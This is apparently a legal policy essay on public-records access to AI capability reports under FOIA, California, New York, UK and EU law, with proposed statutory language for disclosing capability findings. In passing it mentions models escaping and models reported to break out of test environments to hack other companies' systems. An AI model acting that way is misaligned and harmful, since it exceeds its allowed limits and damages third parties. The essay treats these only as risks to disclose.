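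The contractors had argued that headcount shows how much a company can sell. Allied Universal, for instance, sells hours of security guards' time. Johnstone replied that wages, schedules and overheads matter too, so the number of guards is only indirectly connected with sales. The government didn't ask for reconsideration, and the decision became final on 29 December 2025, though other issues in the case were still open, according to Jackson Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In* (2026).

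Even under this definition, the scores of a model that the developer is about to sell are commercial, because they describe a product. The release date is also commercial, since the court accepted that commercial information can include forecasts. It is less clear that the 1.8 estimate is commercial, because the pace of research, like Allied Universal's headcount, is one of many things that affect what a company eventually sells. The same doubt applies to the scores of a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The developer could reply that faster research predicts its future products, and I expect many judges would accept that if the company explained the link in detail.

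Possible damage to a company isn't enough to make information commercial. Pillard (2023), writing for the D.C. Circuit, considered a request for the names of companies that supplied the government with a drug for executions. The suppliers feared a backlash, but the court held that the government hadn't shown the names to be commercial. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Jan. 31, 2023* (2023) adds that the government had also failed to show that some contract terms were confidential. In 2024 the trial judge granted the government's renewed motion, according to the Department of Justice's *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ* (2024). By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a developer can't keep an account of a safety lapse secret merely because customers might leave.

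### What counts as confidential

For 45 years, companies usually had to show that disclosure would hurt them. The D.C. Circuit set the test in National Parks v. Morton (1974), holding that information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company that supplied it. In 1992 the court stopped applying the test to information that companies had provided voluntarily.

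The Supreme Court abandoned the "substantial harm" test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (Gorsuch, 2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country took in food stamps every year. The trial judge ordered the department to release the figures, finding that this could do stores some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three, because the statute's text doesn't mention substantial harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

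The words "at least" leave open whether information loses protection if the government never promised to keep it private. Gorsuch wrote only that the owner must in every case have kept it private. The answer didn't matter to the stores, because the government had long promised them secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* gave agencies a working answer, though it doesn't bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader* (2019) reads it as not currently requiring an assurance when the company submits the information. Under the guidance, information can lose its protection if the agency indicated beforehand that it would publish it.

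A developer's written testing agreement will almost certainly include a promise of confidentiality. A developer that emails CAISI an unrequested report has a weaker claim to confidentiality. CAISI could also weaken that claim for future reports by telling developers in advance that it will publish their headline scores.

The developer must still show that it actually keeps this kind of information private. A reporter could point out that AI companies regularly publish capability scores. The developer could reply that it keeps scores confidential until launch, which is probably enough for a model nobody outside the company has seen. That reply wouldn't work for a score an executive had already disclosed publicly, for example on a podcast.

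### Foreseeable harm and partial release

Congress added its own harm requirement to FOIA in 2016. An agency may now withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Court didn't apply this requirement in Argus Leader because the newspaper made its request before the amendment.

The federal appeals court in New York applied the foreseeable-harm requirement to Exemption 4 in 2022, when the science journalist Charles Seife sought clinical trial records for a drug to treat Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The court held that the requirement protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, and it ruled for the FDA because disclosure would help the drug maker's competitors. The decision restores much of the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court had removed, though the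 harm no longer has to be substantial. CAISI could easily foresee harm from releasing the private tasks, but it would have more trouble showing harm from releasing a score for a model that had since gone on sale.

The 2016 amendment arguably adds nothing to Exemption 4. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. If it prohibits the release of everything Exemption 4 covers, an agency never has to foresee harm before withholding information under the exemption. The Ninth Circuit left this point undecided in the EEO-1 case.

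An agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The reporter can expect CAISI to black out the prompts and leave the headings, but not to rewrite the report. If the reporter sues, CAISI will normally have to produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document and gives the reason for withholding it. The index may be useful because it can show how many reports the agency holds and when they arrived.

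### Classified information, internal advice and other statutes

Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified for national security. CAISI's hacking results are an obvious candidate. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 classified both the process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and the threshold at which models come under the order. Courts rarely second-guess classification, but the 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision on each document.

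The staff memo falls under Exemption 5, which covers, among other things, advice that officials exchange before reaching a decision. The exemption protects the memo's recommendation to seek a delay more securely than the test results it cites, because facts that an agency can separate from the advice usually aren't covered. Protection for the advice ends after 25 years. The exemption generally doesn't cover the developer's own report, because a developer hoping for permission to launch is seeking a decision in its own favor. The Supreme Court refused for that reason to treat Indian tribes' letters to the Interior Department as internal documents in Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users (2001).

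Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. Three such statutes could matter here:

- **Defense Production Act, section 705(d).** Information that the government obtains under this section stays secret if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to national defense. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make developers report on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The section wouldn't cover a report that a developer gave CAISI voluntarily, and it also depends on Congress periodically renewing the Act.
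- **Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.** This protects information about the security of systems such as power grids, if a company volunteers it to the Department of Homeland Security and expressly asks for protection. Sending the same report to CAISI alone wouldn't be enough.
- **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.** This protects threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It could cover a software flaw that a model had found, but hardly a coding score.

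If CAISI applied these rules carefully, the reporter might get the following:

| Part of the file | Main obstacle | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's scores | Exemption 4 | Withhold until the company publishes them |
| Private tasks and prompts | Exemption 4 | Withhold |
| Planned release date | Exemption 4 | Withhold until the launch |
| Estimate that research is 1.8 times as fast | Exemption 4, if it is commercial | Uncertain |
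| CAISI's coding score | Possibly the statute on joint research | The reporter's best claim |
| CAISI's hacking score | Exemption 1 | Withhold |
| Staff recommendation | Exemption 5 | Withhold |
| Headings and dates | None, once CAISI has confirmed that the report exists | Release |

The reporter, like any requester, can sue where they live, where the records are, or in Washington, D.C. This choice matters most for the 1.8 estimate. A reporter who lives in California could use the Ninth Circuit's definition of "commercial".

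### How a developer can try to block release

A 1987 executive order normally requires an agency to notify a company before releasing its confidential material and to give it a chance to object. In the EEO-1 case, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that hadn't objected. A developer should therefore mark the sensitive passages when it submits a report, and make sure someone reads the notices.

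If the agency rejects the objection, the company can sue to stop the release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. The leading case is Chrysler v. Brown (1979), in which Chrysler tried to stop the government from releasing reports on the company's hiring of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that Chrysler couldn't sue under FOIA, because FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold documents but don't require it to. Chrysler couldn't sue under the Trade Secrets Act either, but it could ask a court to review the agency's decision under general administrative law and set the decision aside if it violated the Trade Secrets Act.

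An official who breaks the Trade Secrets Act can face dismissal, a fine and up to a year in prison. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* explains that the Act covers the same information as Exemption 4, so agencies may not release what the exemption covers. When the Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019, it therefore also reduced what agencies could choose to publish. Even if CAISI's director thought the public ought to see a developer's confidential tasks, CAISI would need the company's consent, or a law or valid regulation authorizing the disclosure, to release them.

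A company can also join a requester's suit. After the Agriculture Department lost to the newspaper over the food-stamp figures, it decided not to appeal, but it warned the retailers. Their trade association joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, brought a similar suit under California's public-records law. It had applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to run its cars commercially. Someone requested the application, and the DMV released it with Waymo's redactions, which the requester challenged. In January 2022 Waymo sued the DMV to keep the redacted passages secret. They described how its cars handled emergencies and San Francisco's steep hills, and how the company analyzed crashes. A judge in Sacramento ruled for Waymo the following month.

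Waymo's case resembles a dispute over a capability report because much of the material was about safety. Knowing how a car handles an emergency helps the public judge whether it is safe on the road, but would also help a rival build one. Waymo won partly because nobody argued hard for disclosure. The state had little interest in defending someone else's request, and the requester stayed anonymous. The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking the company's claims, because people can watch Waymo's cars on the street but can't observe an unreleased model.

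*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the public can learn from company submissions about serious health and safety risks and about whether agencies are doing their job, citing Boeing's dealings with the FAA as an example. The opposing argument is that companies will tell agencies less if they expect their submissions to become public. That argument is strongest where submissions are voluntary, as they now mostly are at CAISI.

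For a listed developer, the agency's notice is also a warning that material information may soon come out, and the company may want to publish a fair account first. The requester may be an investor. The finance scholars Antonio Gargano, Alberto Rossi and Russ Wermers found in 2017 that large investors were using FOIA to get FDA records and seemed to profit from what they learned. Such trading is generally legal, because someone who lawfully receives a record from an agency breaches no duty by trading on it. CAISI could remove the requester's head start by posting the records online at the same time it sends them out.

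### Real requests for AI records

The actual dispute that has gone furthest is over the rules for government testing, not a test result. The June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to certain models. An official announced on 1 August that the framework was finished, but the White House didn't publish it. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also cover GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and the government share information about software flaws.

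Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, before the usual 20 working days were up, and its *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to order expedited disclosure. The case moved quickly by FOIA standards, and by mid-September the White House science office had produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of them blacked out. The pages revealed little beyond the fact that two senior officials had taken part in the discussion.

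The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

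| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order of 24 May, cited for the legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026. The claim covering the 28 messages can be challenged. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which courts treat as commercial. But the messages record which customers the government cleared, which was its own decision, much as the loans were the Federal Reserve's. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act also fits poorly, since a list of customers doesn't look like a threat indicator.

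If the framework is the final version, Exemption 5 is a doubtful ground for withholding the framework itself, because the protection for advice generally ends when an agency adopts a policy. The government also relies on a separate privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. Exemption 1 is the government's strongest ground if officials classified the framework properly, though Axios notes that the June order didn't itself designate it as classified.

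Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the plaintiff's argument that officials are using rules nobody else can read to choose which companies may release products. The Next Web made a serious counterargument, that publishing the framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. That could justify withholding the test criteria, but hardly the legal authority or the confidentiality terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework but accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

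Earlier requests sought correspondence more than test results. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFPF v. Dept of Commerce* (2024) sought Commerce Department records that mentioned AI together with the Defense Production Act, the White House or certain named people. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) asked NIST for messages containing words such as "misinformation" and "bias" between its AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and members of the institute's consortium. No court appears to have decided whether the public can obtain a developer's own capability report, so the hypothetical request to CAISI would be the first real test of that question.

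### What Congress can get

FOIA expressly provides that its exemptions don't apply to Congress. A committee can ask CAISI for the entire file, including the prompts, and can issue a subpoena if CAISI refuses. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential estimates of its gas reserves, over the company's objection. Three years later the same court held that an agency doesn't give up an exemption by showing a document to a member of Congress. Under that ruling, a reporter couldn't demand the CAISI file just because a committee had a copy.

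Members of Congress have less power when they aren't acting for a committee. The executive branch usually treats them much like any other requester, although it may choose to be more helpful. In August 2026 a group of senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to models and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Separating the classified material would let the senators discuss the policy publicly without revealing it, but a letter can't compel a reply.

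A developer has no firm protection against disclosure once Congress has the developer's report. Committees often agree to keep business information private, and they usually keep to the agreement. But the Constitution prevents anyone from suing members over what they say in Congress, so a senator who read the 1.8 figure into the record would face at most discipline by the Senate.

### California and New York

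SB 53 exempts most of what California receives under the act from the state's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from whistleblowers. Officials therefore don't have to decide whether each document is commercial or whether releasing it would cause harm.

The public gets anonymized summaries instead. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both must combine the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few large developers that readers might guess which company was behind an unusual incident, which gives officials a reason to be vague. The act doesn't require a similar report on the internal-use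 summaries, though these filings are the most likely to describe an unreleased model.

The state exemption doesn't protect copies held by a federal agency. SB 53 lets California share the documents with the federal government, where they come under FOIA. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only information protected by a federal statute, so the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another federal ground to withhold them. The developer should therefore mark its confidential passages even in a report meant only for the state.

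New York's general public-records law still uses a competitive-harm test, which the Supreme Court dropped from federal public-records law in 2019. The state law protects trade secrets, and other information from companies if disclosure would cause "substantial injury to the competitive position" of the business. In 1995, New York's highest court applied that test to a college bookstore's list of textbooks and found enough harm to keep the list secret. Unless the RAISE Act itself shields a particular filing, a developer would have to show how a rival could use it. That would be easy for the private tasks and much harder for a safety incident.

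### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Three sections of the Act matter most for a capability report.

Section 41 covers information the institute obtained from someone else, if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. It would protect much of a developer's submission. Like Exemption 4, it doesn't readily cover scores the government's own testers produced. Section 43 does, because it covers trade secrets and any information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, whoever created it. But officials can rely on section 43 only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Section 24, on national security, requires the same weighing. Section 23 gives absolute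 protection to material that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them.

FOIA's Exemption 4 has no public-interest balancing test. British officials have to take seriously a requester's argument that the public needs to know about a dangerous capability, even if disclosure would lose the developer money, but the same argument can't overcome a valid Exemption 4 claim in the United States.

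CAISI and the British institute have tested models together, so a reporter whose records request was refused in the United States might file one in Britain. The British government could then also rely on section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects confidential information obtained from other states and Britain's relations with them.

In the European Union, Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents access to documents held by the European Commission, including its AI Office. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It normally has 15 working days to answer, and it must consult the company that supplied the document unless it is clear whether the document can be released.

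The EU's top court has been more willing than American courts to make companies prove harm. In 2020 it let the European Medicines Agency release most of a clinical study of another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease in the Seife case. The court rejected the drug maker PTC Therapeutics' argument that such reports are confidential as a class, and allowed the release because the company hadn't explained specifically how releasing each passage would hurt it.

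Article 78 of the AI Act might change the answer for AI. It requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain under the Act. A developer could argue that this makes every model report presumptively secret, as EU courts have held for the files in some competition investigations. A requester would reply that Article 78 requires officials to protect secrets but doesn't specify which passages are secret, so the company must still show which ones are. The second reading fits the 2020 judgment better, though the EU's courts don't appear to have ruled on the question.

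## Drafting a capability disclosure duty that fits existing law

Lawmakers who want the public to learn sooner about unreleased AI capabilities could put a disclosure duty in securities law, which already has forms, deadlines and an enforcement agency. Alternatively, they could write a separate safety statute.

### Whether securities law should carry the duty

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed proposal for using securities law, modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. The SEC would issue guidance on which AI incidents are material, with examples such as a major outage or the loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Companies would report material incidents under a new item on Form 8-K. Their annual reports would include a standing section on how they use AI, who oversees it and which suppliers they rely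 on.

The proposal would also make more private companies report to the SEC. Since 2012, a private company has generally been able to avoid regular reporting until it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who aren't wealthy or professional investors. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a vehicle that pools many investors' money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the investors behind such vehicles and more of the employees. They also suggest making a company register once it has raised, for example, $1 billion under the main private-placement exemption or has 250 shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Strauss and colleagues wrote, but Anthropic has since listed, so this part now matters most for OpenAI.

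To show that current disclosure falls short, the researchers collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model, GPT-5 nano, classified the tone of 4,952 filings as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most of the filings concerned commercial deals or financial results, and few concerned safety. Companies usually reported AI-related impacts under Item 8.01, the voluntary catch-all, which the researchers read as a sign of confusion about where such news belongs. The largest technology companies filed little, with 14 filings from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

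The study shows what companies chose to announce, but not what they left out. If two-thirds of the filings are good news, companies may be hiding AI failures, or few failures may have been material. About 5% of the filings have no label because the researchers couldn't extract their text, and the study reports no check of the labels against ones assigned by human readers. A better test would start with AI failures known from lawsuits or news reports and count how many the companies had disclosed.

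Strauss and colleagues would base the duty on material impacts because they consider technical thresholds arbitrary. A company would report a change or failure that had affected its operations, customers, compliance or results. They argue that courts and investors already understand these effects. This would spare companies from reporting every test, but it would also exclude most findings about unreleased models. For example, a company would not have to report an unexpectedly high hacking score until it affected the business.

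Investors also may not bear the harm. Suppose a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue finds a 1% chance that its unreleased model will escape and do $50 billion of damage to other people, of which the company would expect to pay $2 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company's expected cost is $20 million, or 0.005% of its revenue. Investors might still worry about the company's reputation, but the people who could lose the $50 billion have much more reason to want the information.

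The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations made the public-safety case in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" and asked for mandatory independent audits. They didn't discuss securities law, but better information for investors alone wouldn't meet their demands.

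Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that competition for markets, not rogue models, drives the risks companies need to disclose. That was easier to believe in October 2025 than in November 2026, when Representative Sara Jacobs complained of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Such a break-in affects the victim's operations but may not affect the developer's, so a disclosure test based on the developer's own business could miss it.

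The SEC also seems unlikely to add a new item to Form 8-K soon. Strauss and colleagues cite the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, in support, but he prefers the general materiality standard to prescribed AI disclosures. Guidance would suit his approach better because it would explain existing rules without adding to them.

Securities law is therefore poorly suited to capability findings, though it works well for reports on how AI affects a company's business. A safety statute can require disclosure based on danger to the public and can cover private developers without changing who must register with the SEC. Its drafters still need to consider securities law, because the findings companies must publish may move share prices.

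### What to publish, and when

The statute should require disclosure when a developer concludes that one of its models has crossed, or may have crossed, a capability threshold in its published safety policy. This is a better trigger than a computing threshold, which is easy to check but is a poor measure of what a model can do, or a fixed test score, which would soon be out of date. A company would also find it awkward to call its own threshold arbitrary or to complain that the state was dictating what it says. The weakness is that the company can rewrite the threshold, so the statute could require it to report under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change.

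The report should give a central estimate, a range and any disagreement by an outside evaluator. A central estimate would have prevented the confusion over "less than 2" in Anthropic's August report. The report should leave out the method behind the finding, because readers don't need the prompts, private tasks or training details, which are usually the strongest trade secrets.

This would answer part of an industry objection. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said a June draft of the FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills, "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. He was objecting to audits and data sharing, which would expose far more than a public statement of results.

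The developer should publish a short statement to everyone at once, through a press release as well as its website. A 500-word limit would keep the developer from burying the finding in a document as long as Anthropic's 186-page report. The four business days allowed for most Form 8-K events may be too few, because researchers often need to repeat a surprising test and a premature announcement can mislead as badly as a late one. A month would give people more time to trade on the finding or leak it, so ten business days is a reasonable compromise.

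### What to protect, and for how long

Insider trading law leaves gaps while a report is confidential. The STOCK Act covers federal officials but not state ones, and courts haven't settled when someone with one company's secrets may trade another company's shares. The disclosure statute could bar anyone who learns of the finding through a job, contract or public office from trading on it, including on prediction markets. The main objection is that this ban would be too broad, because a general-purpose model can affect much of the stock market. Exempting broad index funds and trading plans adopted before the trader learned of the finding would make the ban more tolerable.

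Faster publication would help too. If a developer gets two outside reports a year and keeps each confidential for 30 days, the people who handle them can't trade for 60 days a year. Publishing each within ten business days, or about 14 calendar days, would reduce this to 28 days.

Each redaction needs a reason, and someone who can see the original text has to check that reason. Readers of METR's November assessment couldn't check the redactions because they couldn't see the original. A court would be more independent than an agency, but slower. The most practical arrangement is probably an agency reviewer with a deadline, whose decisions the company can appeal. Companies will reasonably object that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. To reduce that risk, the reviewer could read the most sensitive passages at the company's offices, which would also help keep those passages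 from becoming agency records under FOIA.

When a model is released, secrecy should end for information that customers can then find out themselves, such as a score on a public test. But a developer may never release a model, as with Anthropic's Model 2, so the statute also needs a fixed date when secrecy ends. Most scores will lose their commercial value within a year, but a test method may deserve longer protection. Congress should set these limits before companies submit anything, to avoid compensation claims like Monsanto's.

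Developers also need some protection for estimates that turn out to be wrong, or their lawyers will remove anything informative. The protection should require a reasonable basis as well as good faith, as California's law does, because a company can sincerely believe something it has never checked. It should not cover a false claim about a present fact, such as whether the company ran a test, or an estimate that misleads because the company left out a contrary result.

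### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee. Trahan has since revised it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

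Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

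The table draws on the July text of FRONTIER and three accounts of these proposals: *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026); *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026); and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | What officials might know before the public |
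|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Commerce Department order | Outside assessments and summaries of internal-use risks |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Refuse to approve its release | Evidence supporting a request for approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Department order | The evaluators' own results, even before internal use |
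| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | Federal court order | Warnings of imminent risk, within 72 hours of an assessment |

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is the most useful for testing the drafting choices because it has detailed rules on reports and redactions. It covers both private and listed developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't count a fall in share prices as damage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a public report on each new model's capabilities, but the bill's list of what the report must contain has no general item for capabilities. The report has to include a capability only as part of a catastrophic risk assessment, so a developer might never have to report that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

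The bill deals with early access better than California's law does. A developer that deployed a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could postpone its public report until a wider release, but would have to send it to the Commerce Department by the time of the confidential deployment. A program like the one for Mythos Preview might qualify. But the bill sets no fixed date for publication, so the report could stay secret indefinitely if the wider release never came.

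The largest developers would also need an assessment from a licensed evaluator at least every six months. The evaluator would send each assessment to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill's reporting and assessment sections don't restrict trading during those 30 days. State attorneys general could also request the assessments.

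If a new capability undermined an earlier finding, the evaluator would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. But the publication rule covers only the regular assessments, so the public might not hear about the change for about seven months.

The redaction rules are stronger. A developer must explain each redaction and, in the public version of an outside assessment, may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect specified interests. If federal officials or participating state attorneys general think a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review it within 30 days and may read the original. Journalists and other members of the public can't request a review. The deadline may also be hard to meet, given the criticism in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

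The bill exempts outside assessments from FOIA indefinitely. Secrecy statutes enacted since 2009 must specifically cite Exemption 3 to qualify under it, but this clause cites only FOIA as a whole, which could lead to a lawsuit. The clause also doesn't cover the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, which come under a different section of the bill and are more likely than the assessments to describe unreleased models.

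FRONTIER is weaker on false statements. It bans only knowing falsehoods and false impressions in a model's transparency report, then exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Hardly any knowing falsehood would qualify, so the exemption adds little. The rule doesn't cover honest but careless falsehoods.

The SAFE AI draft could create the most sensitive government records, and FOIA's Exemption 4 might not protect the evaluators' own results. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let CAISI limit the "rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce such a limit, officials would need estimates similar to METR's figure for Anthropic.

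SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so investors would have more reason to care about harm to the public. This effect may be small, however. Even if the conglomerate in the earlier example had to pay all $50 billion, its expected cost would be only 0.125% of its revenue.

In September, before introducing MONITOR, Schiff supported independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Under the bill, a refusal to approve a model could matter to investors as much as the rejection of a new drug, so the law should specify when the company or the government must announce it.

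Anthropic's draft addresses the risks of automated AI research, which Hashim considers an improvement on FRONTIER. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so readers would have less reason to trust a redacted finding.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues focuses on testing and blocking models and doesn't cover redactions, FOIA or trading. These omitted issues may become urgent before Congress votes on any of the bills, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

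### Sample language, and how it could fail

A drafter could add these four sentences to any of the bills:

1. "Within 10 business days after concluding that it has crossed, or may plausibly have crossed, a capability threshold in any safety policy it has published, a developer shall issue to the general public a statement of no more than 500 words giving its central estimate, its range of uncertainty and any disagreement by an outside evaluator, but need not reveal test questions, prompts or training methods."
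2. "Until the developer issues the statement, no person who knows of the finding through employment, contract or public office may trade a security or event contract whose price the finding is likely to affect, except through a diversified fund or under a plan adopted before learning of the finding."
3. "The developer may redact a report under this Act only as far as necessary to protect a trade secret, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and shall give its reason for each redaction and the full text to the Under Secretary, who shall approve or reject the redaction within 30 days; an approval ends when the developer releases the model or after one year, whichever is earlier, unless the Under Secretary renews it."
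4. "A developer is not liable under this section for an estimate that it labeled as an estimate and honestly held on a reasonable basis, unless it misstated a present fact or left out a known result whose omission made the estimate misleading."

In August 2026, the first sentence would probably have required Anthropic to publish its central estimate, because the company privately thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The words "any safety policy" matter because Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it publishes under California law. A developer could still avoid the duty by publishing vaguer thresholds or never recording a conclusion. A written warning from an outside evaluator could be a second trigger, though an evaluator that depends on the company for access might hesitate to send one. The sentence also wouldn't require a company to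 announce that it had canceled a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, unless the model had crossed a threshold.

The trading ban would work least well inside the developer, because it starts only when the company reaches a conclusion about a threshold. Until then, ordinary insider trading rules would have to cover staff who had learned how good the model was by using it. People would also struggle to tell which securities the finding was "likely to affect", so the regulator could publish one standing list of these securities for all reports.

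The third sentence depends on the office meeting its deadline, and it doesn't settle what happens on day 31. If redactions lapsed automatically, the developer might have to publish a dangerous method because an official was late. If they stood automatically, companies would gain by sending more redactions than the office could review. A reasonable compromise would let security redactions stand, but let trade-secret redactions lapse if the office hadn't ruled on them after another 30 days. A company that lost a real trade secret that way might still seek compensation.

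The fourth sentence could encourage ranges too wide to be useful. Even METR's range for Anthropic was wide, so the central estimate is essential. The protection applies only to liability under the new section, so investors could still sue a listed developer under Rule 10b-5. Extending it to securities suits might make companies more candid, but it could also protect a company that used a safety report to mislead investors. Companies need the extension less because *Omnicare* already gives sincere opinions some protection.
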